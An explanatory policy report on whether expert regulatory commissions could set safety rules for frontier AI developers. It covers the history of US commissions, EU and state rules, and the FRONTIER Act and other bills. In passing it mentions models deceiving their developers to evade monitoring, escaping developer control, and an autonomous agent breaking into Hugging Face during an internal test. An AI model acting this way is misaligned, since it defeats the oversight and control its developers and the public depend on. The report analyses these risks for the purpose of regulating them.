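# Could expert regulatory commissions set and enforce safety rules for frontier AI developers?

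## What is an expert regulatory commission, and what would it regulate in AI?

An expert regulatory commission is a permanent public body of specialists that a legislature authorizes to regulate one field. Its members write binding rules, decide cases under them and punish violations. The United States has used commissions for railroads, stock exchanges, broadcasting and nuclear power, and one of them, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has policed unfair business practices for more than a century. The question is whether a similar commission could set and enforce safety rules for the few companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models.

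### The powers of a commission

In 2024 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, examined the powers a new AI agency might need, using the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a model. The broadest power is rule-making. Congress tends to write laws in general terms and leave the technical details to an agency, which publishes a draft rule, invites comments, and then issues a final rule that binds everyone it covers. Another power is licensing, which means giving official permission for an activity that would otherwise be illegal. A license applies to one firm or product at a time, and the agency can attach conditions to it or revoke it. Drug approval works much like this, since a company may not market a new medicine until the FDA agrees. The AI Now Institute attributes the FDA's strength to this control over which drugs can be sold.

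An agency also needs to investigate. Depending on the statute, its staff can inspect premises, demand documents and compel testimony, and the FTC may study a whole industry without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing. If the staff conclude that a firm has broken a rule, the agency can often hold a hearing and decide the case itself, which is called administrative adjudication. The order binds the parties and may serve as a precedent. Sanctions include fines, recalls and debarment, which the FDA uses to ban people from the industry, such as a clinical researcher who has falsified records.

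Most of these powers are divided between courts and legislatures. A court decides disputes brought to it, looking mainly at what has already happened between the parties, and the same judge may hear cases on unrelated subjects. A legislature can act on its own initiative and for the whole country, but it acts through general statutes and has to pass a new one if the first turns out badly. A commission deals with one subject. It can open its own investigations and amend its own rules within limits the legislature sets, and courts can overturn decisions that exceed those limits.

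A commission, in the strict sense, has several members who vote. Congress gave the FTC five commissioners with overlapping seven-year terms and allowed no more than three from the same party. Hovenkamp's *Federal Trade Commission Act (1914)* explains this arrangement as a limit on control from any single source. Commissioners have also usually had for-cause removal protection, which let the president dismiss them only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty, though a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 changed the law on this. The Environmental Protection Agency instead has a single administrator, who can decide faster than five commissioners and is easier to hold responsible. An office inside a department has even less independence, because its chief answers to a cabinet secretary, who answers to the president. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's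 unit for testing advanced AI models, is such an office. An advantage of this structure is that an elected president can steer the office along with the rest of the government's policy.

### From railroads to James Landis

The first major federal regulatory commission, the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), oversaw railroads. In the 1870s several Midwestern states tried to hold down freight charges by writing maximum rates into statute, which was technically harder than legislators had expected. In 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate journeys that crossed their borders, and Congress filled the gap by creating the ICC on February 4, 1887. According to the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*, this made railroads the first industry under federal regulation, though Congress had already subjected steamboats to inspection. The ICC had five members with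 six-year terms, and they could have no financial connection with a railroad, according to Milestone Documents' *Interstate Commerce Act*. As vLex's *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)* describes it, the commissioners could set aside an unjust rate but could not replace it with a new one.

The FTC followed in 1914. Congress outlawed "unfair methods of competition" and left the phrase vague so that the commissioners would work out its meaning case by case. Under the *Federal Trade Commission Act 38 Stat. 717 (1914)*, their findings of fact bind the courts if testimony supports them.

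A historical study from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that Congress mostly wanted these commissioners not as experts but as a substitute for juries, whose verdicts on what counted as a "reasonable" rate varied from one courtroom to the next. Of the 43 people who served on the ICC up to 1935, only 22 had substantial experience of railroads or their regulation, even counting former brakemen, and 15 had been elected politicians or party employees. At the FTC, 6 of 25 had worked or written on antitrust. The commissioners would learn on the job, and their long terms gave them time to do so. As Walker Hines, a railroad lawyer of the period, put it, "Men become good commissioners by being commissioners." Presidents began to appoint specialists routinely only with the radio and securities commissions of the late 1920s and 1930s.

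These counts show that members of the early commissions acquired much of their expertise in office, not that the commissions lacked it. A railroad commissioner who needed three years to master freight rates could still use that knowledge in the fourth, but what a commissioner learns about AI may be outdated by then, so the precedent is less reassuring for AI.

James Landis made the classic defense of specialist agencies in 1938 in *The Administrative Process*, a set of lectures given at Yale. Landis, who had helped design the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and chaired it before becoming dean of Harvard Law School, called such agencies "our generation's answer to the inadequacy of the judicial and the legislative processes". The last lecture, *Administrative Policies and the Courts*, uses railroad rates as a leading example. Courts had judged individual rates in individual lawsuits,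 so they never had to consider how their rulings affected a railroad's total revenue. Legislatures could consider the rates as a whole but lacked the technique. A commission could consider the entire rate structure and give orders for the future.

From this Landis drew a general principle about which questions courts should decide. Everyone agreed that courts must have the last word on questions of law, and he proposed defining these as the questions lawyers are equipped to decide. Questions such as what a generating station is worth, or how a trade practice affects competition, should go to people who deal with such things daily, the "men bred to the facts". He said that where judges had insisted on redoing the factual work, rate cases had dragged on for ten or fifteen years and cost millions of dollars; the record in one New York telephone case ran to 36,893 pages.

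He did not ask courts to trust just any official. Following Justice Louis Brandeis, he tied the finality of an agency's findings to its procedure: a hearing, evidence, written reasons. Other justices were unpersuaded that procedure was enough. In 1936 the SEC had refused to let a promoter withdraw a suspect filing, because withdrawal would have kept an attempted fraud out of public view, and the Supreme Court not only ruled against it but compared its conduct to the Star Chamber, the English royal court notorious for arbitrary justice. (Landis thought the refusal was, at worst, a technical error.)

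Critics also objected that the commissions were undemocratic. In 1937 the Brownlow Committee, which advised President Franklin Roosevelt on the organization of government, complained of a "headless 'fourth branch'" that no elected person controlled. Landis answered that departmental control was largely nominal, since a secretary with a hundred other duties cannot properly supervise a bureau, and the bureau chief who does the work lacks the public standing that would make him answerable for it. This is a fair point about secretaries, but it doesn't address the larger worry. In *James Landis and the Dilemmas of Administrative Government*, Cuéllar (2015) argues that if agencies are in effect making law, it is not obvious why they should escape the trade-offs that elected lawmakers have to take responsibility for. He also finds little in Landis about the tunnel vision of specialists. Landis later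 came partly around to his critics' view and favored more presidential coordination. In his report to President-elect Kennedy, Landis (1960) listed delay in deciding cases first among the agencies' problems, much the same fault that he had once blamed on judges.

### What a frontier developer does

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A single general-purpose model can write software, summarize a contract and advise on a laboratory procedure. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates that five to ten firms in the United States spend the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars needed to build the most capable models. Laws define frontier developers by the computing power used to train a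 model, the company's revenue, or both.

Safety rules could apply at several stages of a frontier AI developer's work. During training, a model acquires its abilities and possibly a tendency to deceive its developers, but these traits are hardest to measure at that stage. A rule might require the company to pause training at intervals and check for them. Rules on testing could specify which dangers the company must look for, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and who can see the results.

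Security is a separate matter. One risk is that someone copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which for most purposes gives them the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a foreign adversary could use a stolen, unpublished algorithm to build powerful models of its own, and that an employee who wasn't properly vetted could commit sabotage.

Companies also use models internally. A developer might use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets or do AI research, and a rule about products on sale would not cover either use. Release is the obvious point at which to require a license, or to require developers to publish test results first. After release, incident reporting rules would require the developer to tell the commission about serious failures and security breaches, so that the commission could act and other companies could learn from them.

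The rules could also vary in strictness. Of the options in Ball and Ramakrishnan, the mildest is disclosure and the most intensive resembles nuclear regulation, with a license for each site, continuous inspection, security clearances and formal operator training. In between, a developer might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or bring in independent auditors before its riskiest decisions.

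### Regulating a model, a use or a company

A legislature has to decide what brings someone under the commission's authority. The trigger could be a property of a model, a way of using AI, or a characteristic of a company.

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have regulated AI models whose training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A later amendment added a minimum computing cost of $100 million. Nobody had shown that danger begins at 10^26. The figure was a proxy for "the next generation of models", and it quickly became outdated. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that performs better when it uses more computing power to answer a question after training. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding and almost certainly fell below the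 threshold.

Even counting the operations is difficult. If a company uses one model to generate training data for another, does that computing count? If a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, does the repeated part count twice? Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that states would answer these questions differently and that companies would arrange their training to stay just under the limit. A statute could instead name dangerous abilities directly, but developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

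Their example of regulation by use is Texas House Bill 1709, which was under consideration until March 2025 and would have required impact assessments wherever AI had a material effect on access to jobs, loans, insurance and the like. They argue that a small business advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. This is a good criticism of that bill but a weaker one of use-based rules in general, because the bill was about discrimination, and a ban on a few hazardous uses need not be as broad. Their more fundamental argument is that if a model has learned to deceive people, the customer using it is badly placed to notice and may be the one deceived.

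So they would regulate the company. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI developers to banks, which governments supervise because a bank's products can turn risky overnight if its internal processes fail. Approving the product makes sense for medicines, since what a manufacturer does after a medicine leaves the factory does not usually make it more dangerous. AI developers are closer to banks because they keep modifying their models, connecting them to other software and watching for attacks. Regulating the company also makes the law easier to draft, because no one has to define a "new model" if the company must report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in anything it is training, storing or running.

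A company could try to stay under the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but this doesn't look like a serious obstacle. Banking and labor law already have tests for treating related firms as one, and there are so few developers that the split would be easy to spot. The main objection is that the rule covers too little. If dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models, a firm spending far less than $1 billion could release one that helps people make a biological weapon, and the commission would have no authority over that firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they don't have a very good answer. They maintain that the largest developers would need special oversight even then, and they recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. The AI Now Institute objects that computing thresholds measure size and so don't capture how closely risk depends on where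 a system is used. The same objection applies to spending thresholds.

The objection matters much more for misuse by outsiders than for stolen weights, sabotage, or a model that deceives its own developer, all of which arise inside the company. On balance, the company seems the better main trigger for a commission's oversight, because the commission would supervise continuously anyway. That trigger would need a supplement, perhaps a power to designate a smaller developer whose model has clearly shown a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider something similar in a note and advise caution. Such a power would also bring back developers' incentive not to look for dangerous abilities.

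### What a commission would need

Besides a clear definition of whom to regulate, an effective commission would need a workable way to make rules and the authority to replace bad ones. The ICC at first lacked that authority over rates. The commission would also need to know what happens inside the companies, sooner than commissioners could learn it on the job. Its penalties would have to be large enough to deter companies from breaking the rules. Violations of the 1887 act carried fines of up to $5,000, and the AI Now Institute says the penalties of agencies like the FTC are little more than a routine expense for the largest technology firms.

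Someone other than the regulated firms would also have to control the commission. Landis experienced industry pressure himself when he chaired the Civil Aeronautics Board in the 1940s, where he tried to block airline expansion and opposed subsidies. Cuéllar recounts that the airlines campaigned against his reappointment and President Truman declined to renominate him.

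## Who oversees frontier developers now, and what would Congress's bills change?

No federal statute makes an American agency responsible for writing safety rules for frontier developers. The binding rules come from the European Union and a few states. Members of Congress have drafted several bills that would add federal rules, but none of the leading ones would create a commission. The most detailed, the FRONTIER Act, would split the work between the secretary of commerce and a new official whom the secretary appoints.

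### The European AI Office

In 2024 the European Union passed its AI Act, which puts the European Commission in charge of the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission does this work through its AI Office, which is part of its staff. The Commission is the EU's executive, and its members are mostly politicians nominated by national governments, so it isn't an expert commission of the kind that Landis defended.

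The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, examine a model or appoint outside experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that comes to $600 million.

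The European Commission can also change the computing threshold without new legislation, and it can designate a model below the threshold if the model's abilities warrant it. A rule based on company size would need a similar supplementary power. By December 2026 the Office had held its enforcement powers for only four months, too short to show how it would use them against a company that resisted.

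### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

The nearest federal equivalent is CAISI, the testing unit in the Commerce Department. Its staff study dangerous abilities in AI models, but they need developers' cooperation to see unreleased models. They can't write binding rules or fine anyone. In *United States*, a survey of frontier AI rules, Baker McKenzie lawyer Tam writes that the Trump administration has mostly preferred voluntary safeguards, such as a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

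President Trump signed the Accord on September 29, 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump described it as "morally binding", but no court could enforce it. The FTC might conceivably enforce a safety commitment indirectly, by treating a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice.

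On October 4 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (October 2026). Clayton chaired a regulatory commission, the SEC, from 2017 to 2020, but the Force is a different kind of body. A president can use such a body to coordinate federal agencies, but it can give orders to private companies only where a statute provides that power, and Congress has passed no such statute for frontier safety.

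The administration has been more willing to use compulsion against the states. A December 2025 executive order directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from part of a federal broadband program. In July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state AI laws. In response, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argued that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to displace state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC has the stronger argument about the executive order. A president can direct federal lawyers to sue a state, but the power to override state law generally has to come from Congress or the Constitution.

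### What the states require

California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train models using more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework explaining how they look for catastrophic risks and what they do when they find one. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can sue violators for up to $1 million per violation. In September 2026 the state added a registry for AI auditors under Assembly Bill 1405.

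New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It requires similar disclosures and sets up an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers and is led by a single superintendent. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 goes further than either state's law on outside checks by requiring annual independent compliance audits from 2028. Connecticut has a narrower law, which Tam describes as focused on internal channels for reporting risks and whistleblower protection.

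Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act created a commission. California and New York gave the work to existing parts of the executive branch, while Illinois relies on auditors. Using existing offices was probably the quickest way to put a law into effect, but it means an emergency management office receives reports about the behavior of AI models.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a broad draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office lists a subtitle on CAISI in the draft's first title. After seven weeks of comments, they turned the parts about the Commerce Department into a separate bill, H.R. 9925, and introduced it on July 23 with two more sponsors from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the bill pending in the House Energy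 and Commerce Committee in September.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) leaves out CAISI and creates the post of Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The secretary of commerce would fill the post without Senate confirmation. The bill sets no term of office, requires no technical qualifications and provides no protection against dismissal. Its expert panels would advise only on licenses for auditors. It authorizes no budget beyond a fee that covers the cost of registering developers. The under secretary would run an office inside a department, a structure very different from that of the five-member FTC.

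The bill divides frontier developers into three groups by size. A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. A very large one has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. Each group must meet the duties of the groups below it, and very large developers have the heaviest duties.

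The Under Secretary's power to make rules is, in the words of Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, "narrow". Three sets of rules would be due within 180 days of enactment, after public notice and comment:

- minimum requirements for the safety frameworks that large developers must publish, which the Under Secretary would then review every year;
- licensing and oversight of independent verification organizations (IVOs), the private bodies that would assess the very large developers;
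- criteria for deciding when a change to a model or a framework is big enough to trigger new duties.

The Under Secretary could also write rules on the format of reports and on what companies may black out in them, but would have no general power to make any rule needed for safety. If the office decided that a training method was too dangerous to allow, it would have to impose the ban through the requirements for frameworks, and a court might not accept that.

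The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them, even though they must capture the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary must also take into account advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. Such advances let a company reach the same abilities with less computing, so the computing threshold would often need to be lowered. If a model below 10^26 operations turned out to be dangerous, the office would have to ask Congress for a new law, whereas the European Commission could act alone.

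### Audits, assessments and fines

Large developers would have to hire an auditor every year, and the auditor would check whether the company had followed its own framework. A weak framework, faithfully followed, would pass. The IVOs would address this at the very large developers by judging whether the framework and the company's other safeguards are good enough. They would report at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, and the company would have to give them unredacted records and access to its staff and systems. Their work would cover models that the company uses only internally. (Whether licensed private assessors would be better or worse at this than public officials is a question for a later section.)

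IVOs would apply a standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. Because the standard weighs risk against benefits, it sets no upper limit on risk, and a very useful model could pass with a higher chance of catastrophe than a less useful one. An IVO would also have to estimate the benefits of a new model, which is no easier than estimating the risks.

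If an IVO finds, for example, that a company's safeguards against misuse for biological weapons are too weak, it recommends a fix. The company has 14 days to describe in writing what it has done or intends to do, and the IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, the company must send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings that includes this opinion. The bill is vague about what happens if the company's response is inadequate. It punishes a company that refuses to hire an IVO, denies it access, misses a report or lies in one, but the list of punishable acts doesn't include an inadequate response to a recommendation. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might fill the gap, but breaking those rules isn't on the list either.

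A similar problem affects the frameworks. Trahan's office describes them as conforming to the Under Secretary's minimum requirements. But the section that requires companies to publish a framework has its own list of what it must contain and never refers to those requirements, and the fines are for violating that section. A court would probably read the two parts together, but a company's lawyers could argue otherwise. The drafters could remove that argument by adding one sentence.

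For the violations the bill covers, the fine is up to $1 million for each day a violation continues, so one lasting a year could cost $365 million. The Under Secretary couldn't impose the fine. The federal attorney general, or a state attorney general who has signed up to receive the reports, would have to sue, and a judge would decide. This is where the bill departs furthest from the commission model, because the office that knows most about a company would neither bring the case nor decide it. The bill also gives the Under Secretary no power to summon witnesses or inspect premises, though the office could order an extra assessment at any time and ask to see the unredacted IVO reports and the material behind them.

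A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the office, less time than California allows. Such incidents include unauthorized access to model weights, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving the company to get around its monitoring. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell law enforcement within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is also wider than California's, which counts a theft of weights only if someone dies or is injured. Large developers would report every three months on the risks from their internal use of models.

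### How an emergency order would work

The secretary of commerce can order a stop to a model on the ground of an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. An IVO that finds such a risk must refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours.

The secretary could start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment that the risk exists. The secretary would normally first give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if there were no time. The order could cover a whole model or only some uses or customers, and it could apply to training and internal use. It would take effect as soon as the company received it. By default, it would also cover models the company later trained in substantial part on the forbidden model's outputs.

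A provisional order lasts 45 days at most. The company has ten days to request a hearing, at which the secretary must support the order with adequate evidence. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. After that, or if the company doesn't request a hearing, the secretary can issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed with a new written finding.

These deadlines are tight. If the company asks for a hearing on the tenth day and the secretary takes the full 30 days, only five days remain before the provisional order lapses. The secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in effect, and can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. A department that missed the deadline would therefore lose its power to restrict the model until new facts emerged. The limit protects companies from an order that drags on without proof, but an office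 that doesn't exist yet would have to make a technical judgment quickly.

Courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, except to hear constitutional claims. The company could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Defying an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

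The same section would bar any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. The president could still press the secretary to stop a model or leave it alone.

### State laws and whistleblowers

The June draft would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill would block state laws on fewer subjects, but with no time limit. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and apply their general laws. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of statute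 the clause is aimed at, although the word "new" might suggest that existing state laws would survive.

The bill also has no delayed start for preemption, so states would presumably lose these powers on the day it became law. Large developers wouldn't have to publish federal frameworks until a year later. If the office took its full 180 days over the licensing rules, the deadline for hiring an IVO would fall about eighteen months after enactment at the earliest. California's requirements would thus lapse well before anything replaced them. A clause keeping state laws in force until the federal duties began would solve this.

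*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, points out that states would give up working laws for a federal system that a court might later strike down. It also objects that the July bill dropped the June draft's industry-wide protections for whistleblowers. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes further and complains that whistleblowers would have no avenue for reporting a violation. That is an overstatement, because any member of the public, including an employee, could submit a confidential incident report to the Under Secretary. But the bill would not stop an employer from firing an employee who did so, which is a serious omission when the regulator has no inspectors.

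In the sponsors' announcement, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he also wanted some flaws fixed.

On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised version, and her office said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The main change is that federal law would preempt only weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in place. According to a Politico report summarized in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits and disclosure on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

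A federal floor would remove the worst of the timing problem, since California could keep enforcing any stricter rules. But somebody would have to decide which law is stricter. If a state required fewer reports but imposed larger fines, the answer wouldn't be obvious, and companies would probably take the question to court.

### The other bills

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), from Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX), would let the Department of Homeland Security stop a model. The department would have 90 days to write rules requiring companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and companies would have to report incidents to it within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.

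Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the bill might not have covered that breach. It excludes incidents that occur during structured testing and applies to systems that a company offers to others, whereas the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. If "the system" means the particular model, a new model would be exempt when its behavior is least familiar. The FRONTIER Act is much better on this point because it covers internal use and development.

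Anthropic has drafted its own bill, the AEGIS Act, and shared it privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes duties that resemble the FRONTIER Act's: safety plans, public reports, incident reports to the Commerce Department and regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. The bill would also protect whistleblowers. The big difference is that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop a model, and every other agency would lose the power to suspend one. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk involving a biological weapon, a cyberattack or its escape from its developer's control.

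Requiring a judge's approval guards against a secretary who would use a shutdown order to punish a company the president dislikes. But it also requires the department to prove a technical case to a generalist before a shutdown, an arrangement Landis thought unsuited to such questions. Anthropic would be subject to the law, so it has an interest in making shutdowns hard to obtain, though a company could also want that for good reasons.

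Three more House members, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, released an outline of a SAFE AI Act in November, but it is not yet a bill.

| Bill | Body | Head | Rule-making power | Power to stop a model | Maximum penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Commerce Department | Under Secretary for rules and licenses; secretary for emergency orders | Framework requirements, IVO licensing, criteria for major changes, higher thresholds | Secretary's order, effective at once; court review after the final order | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million a day and prison for defying an emergency order |
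| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Secretary | Rules requiring companies to be able to shut systems down | Department's order, after consultation | $2 million a day; $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |
| Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act | Commerce Department and a federal court | Secretary; a judge decides on suspension | Registration of outside evaluators | Only a federal judge, at the department's request | No figure in Baker Botts's account |

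### Earlier designs

Earlier proposals also relied mostly on departments. The AI Safety Review Office bill, which Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced in December 2024, would have created an office in the Commerce Department and required developers to get a license before deploying the most capable models. That power is stronger than any in the FRONTIER Act, which lets a company release a model unless the secretary steps in. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers that deployed an advanced model without taking part would have paid at least $1 million a day, and the department would have sent Congress a plan for permanent oversight.

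California came closer to a commission with the vetoed SB 1047. The bill's final version would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, including specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction, and people from the AI industry and the open-source community. The governor would have appointed five members and legislative leaders four. The Board would have approved regulations on which models the law covered and how auditors should work. But it would have been part of a state agency, and it would have lacked most of a commission's powers, including those to investigate companies and decide cases.

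Senator Michael Bennet's Digital Platform Commission Act, first introduced in 2022, would have created a five-member commission to make rules for digital platforms, investigate them and fine them. None of the AI bills in the table uses this structure. Their sponsors appear to have put speed and clear political responsibility ahead of independence. They could also use the existing Commerce and Homeland Security departments, while a new commission would need offices, a budget and five confirmed members before it could issue its first rule.

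### What the new Congress could pass

In the November 2026 elections the Democrats won both chambers, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and by 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. From January the Democrats will decide which bills reach the floor, and their committee chairs will be able to summon executives and demand documents. Lieu, who joins the House leadership, hopes to pass his bill in the final weeks of the old Congress. Any bill that hasn't passed before the old Congress ends, including the FRONTIER Act, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

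Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so the Democrats would need four Republicans. If the president vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every member voted, that would be 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. President Trump asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in his legislative framework of March 2026, so he could well veto a strong licensing or shutdown law, although he might sign a weaker bill that displaced state laws.

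In exchange, the Republicans and much of the industry want preemption, which would override state AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, estimates that this would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Almost all of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. A more persuasive argument is that a company can't easily follow rules that conflict. At a debate on December 1, the association's head, Matt Schruers, gave examples from online child safety, where some states require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it. He gave less evidence of conflict in frontier safety, where the California and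 New York laws are fairly similar.

At the same debate, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, said that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. He also criticized a three-year ban on state laws, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The June draft limited the ban to three years, but the bill as introduced has no end date, which makes his objection stronger.

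Opposition to preemption crosses party lines. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. But a senator can defend the states' right to legislate without wanting a new federal regulator, so the vote is weak evidence about whether 67 senators would override a veto of a bill creating one.

A presidential veto can't block state laws, and Democrats can protect SB 53 and the RAISE Act from federal preemption by passing no federal law, although the Justice Department could still challenge both in court. Democrats also gained full control of six more state governments in November, and Fiefia plans to reintroduce his safety bill in Utah. Democrats therefore have less reason to accept a federal law that would cap state rules, which explains why Trahan was able to rewrite her bill. Her new version protects more of the existing state laws,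 but it gives up the uniform national standard that might have won enough Republican votes to override a veto.

Congress could attach a safety provision to a bill that the president badly wants, such as the annual defense bill. In November, members of both parties were trying to add limits on chip exports to that bill. A short provision, perhaps on incident reports or emergency orders, would be easier to add than the charter of a new commission. Committee politics also favor small steps. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Kill Switch Act to Homeland Security, and some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a select panel on AI because it would take subjects away from them.

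## Why not leave safety rules to courts or legislatures?

Congress could also create no regulator and rely on lawsuits to keep AI developers careful. Under tort law, people can sue whoever harms them, and a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to prevent accidents. Or Congress could write the safety rules itself, in enough detail to leave an agency little to decide. Either course would avoid the expense of a commission and the risk that the industry comes to control it, so a commission is worth having only if courts and legislatures would do the job badly.

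### How liability is meant to work

Courts apply two main rules when a company causes harm. Under strict liability, the company pays for any harm it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts keep strict liability mostly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, surveys the theory in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). Strict liability and negligence both lead companies to take the right amount of care if the companies pay for all the harm the rule makes them responsible for. Such a company will buy a precaution whenever it costs less than the damages it is likely to prevent, which is also when society would want it to.

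But under the negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to do less of a risky activity. A careful AI developer might train and release more models than it would if it had to pay for those accidents.

### Shavell's four factors

In practice, companies don't always pay for the harm they cause. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identified four factors that decide whether liability or regulation is the better way to control a risk: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

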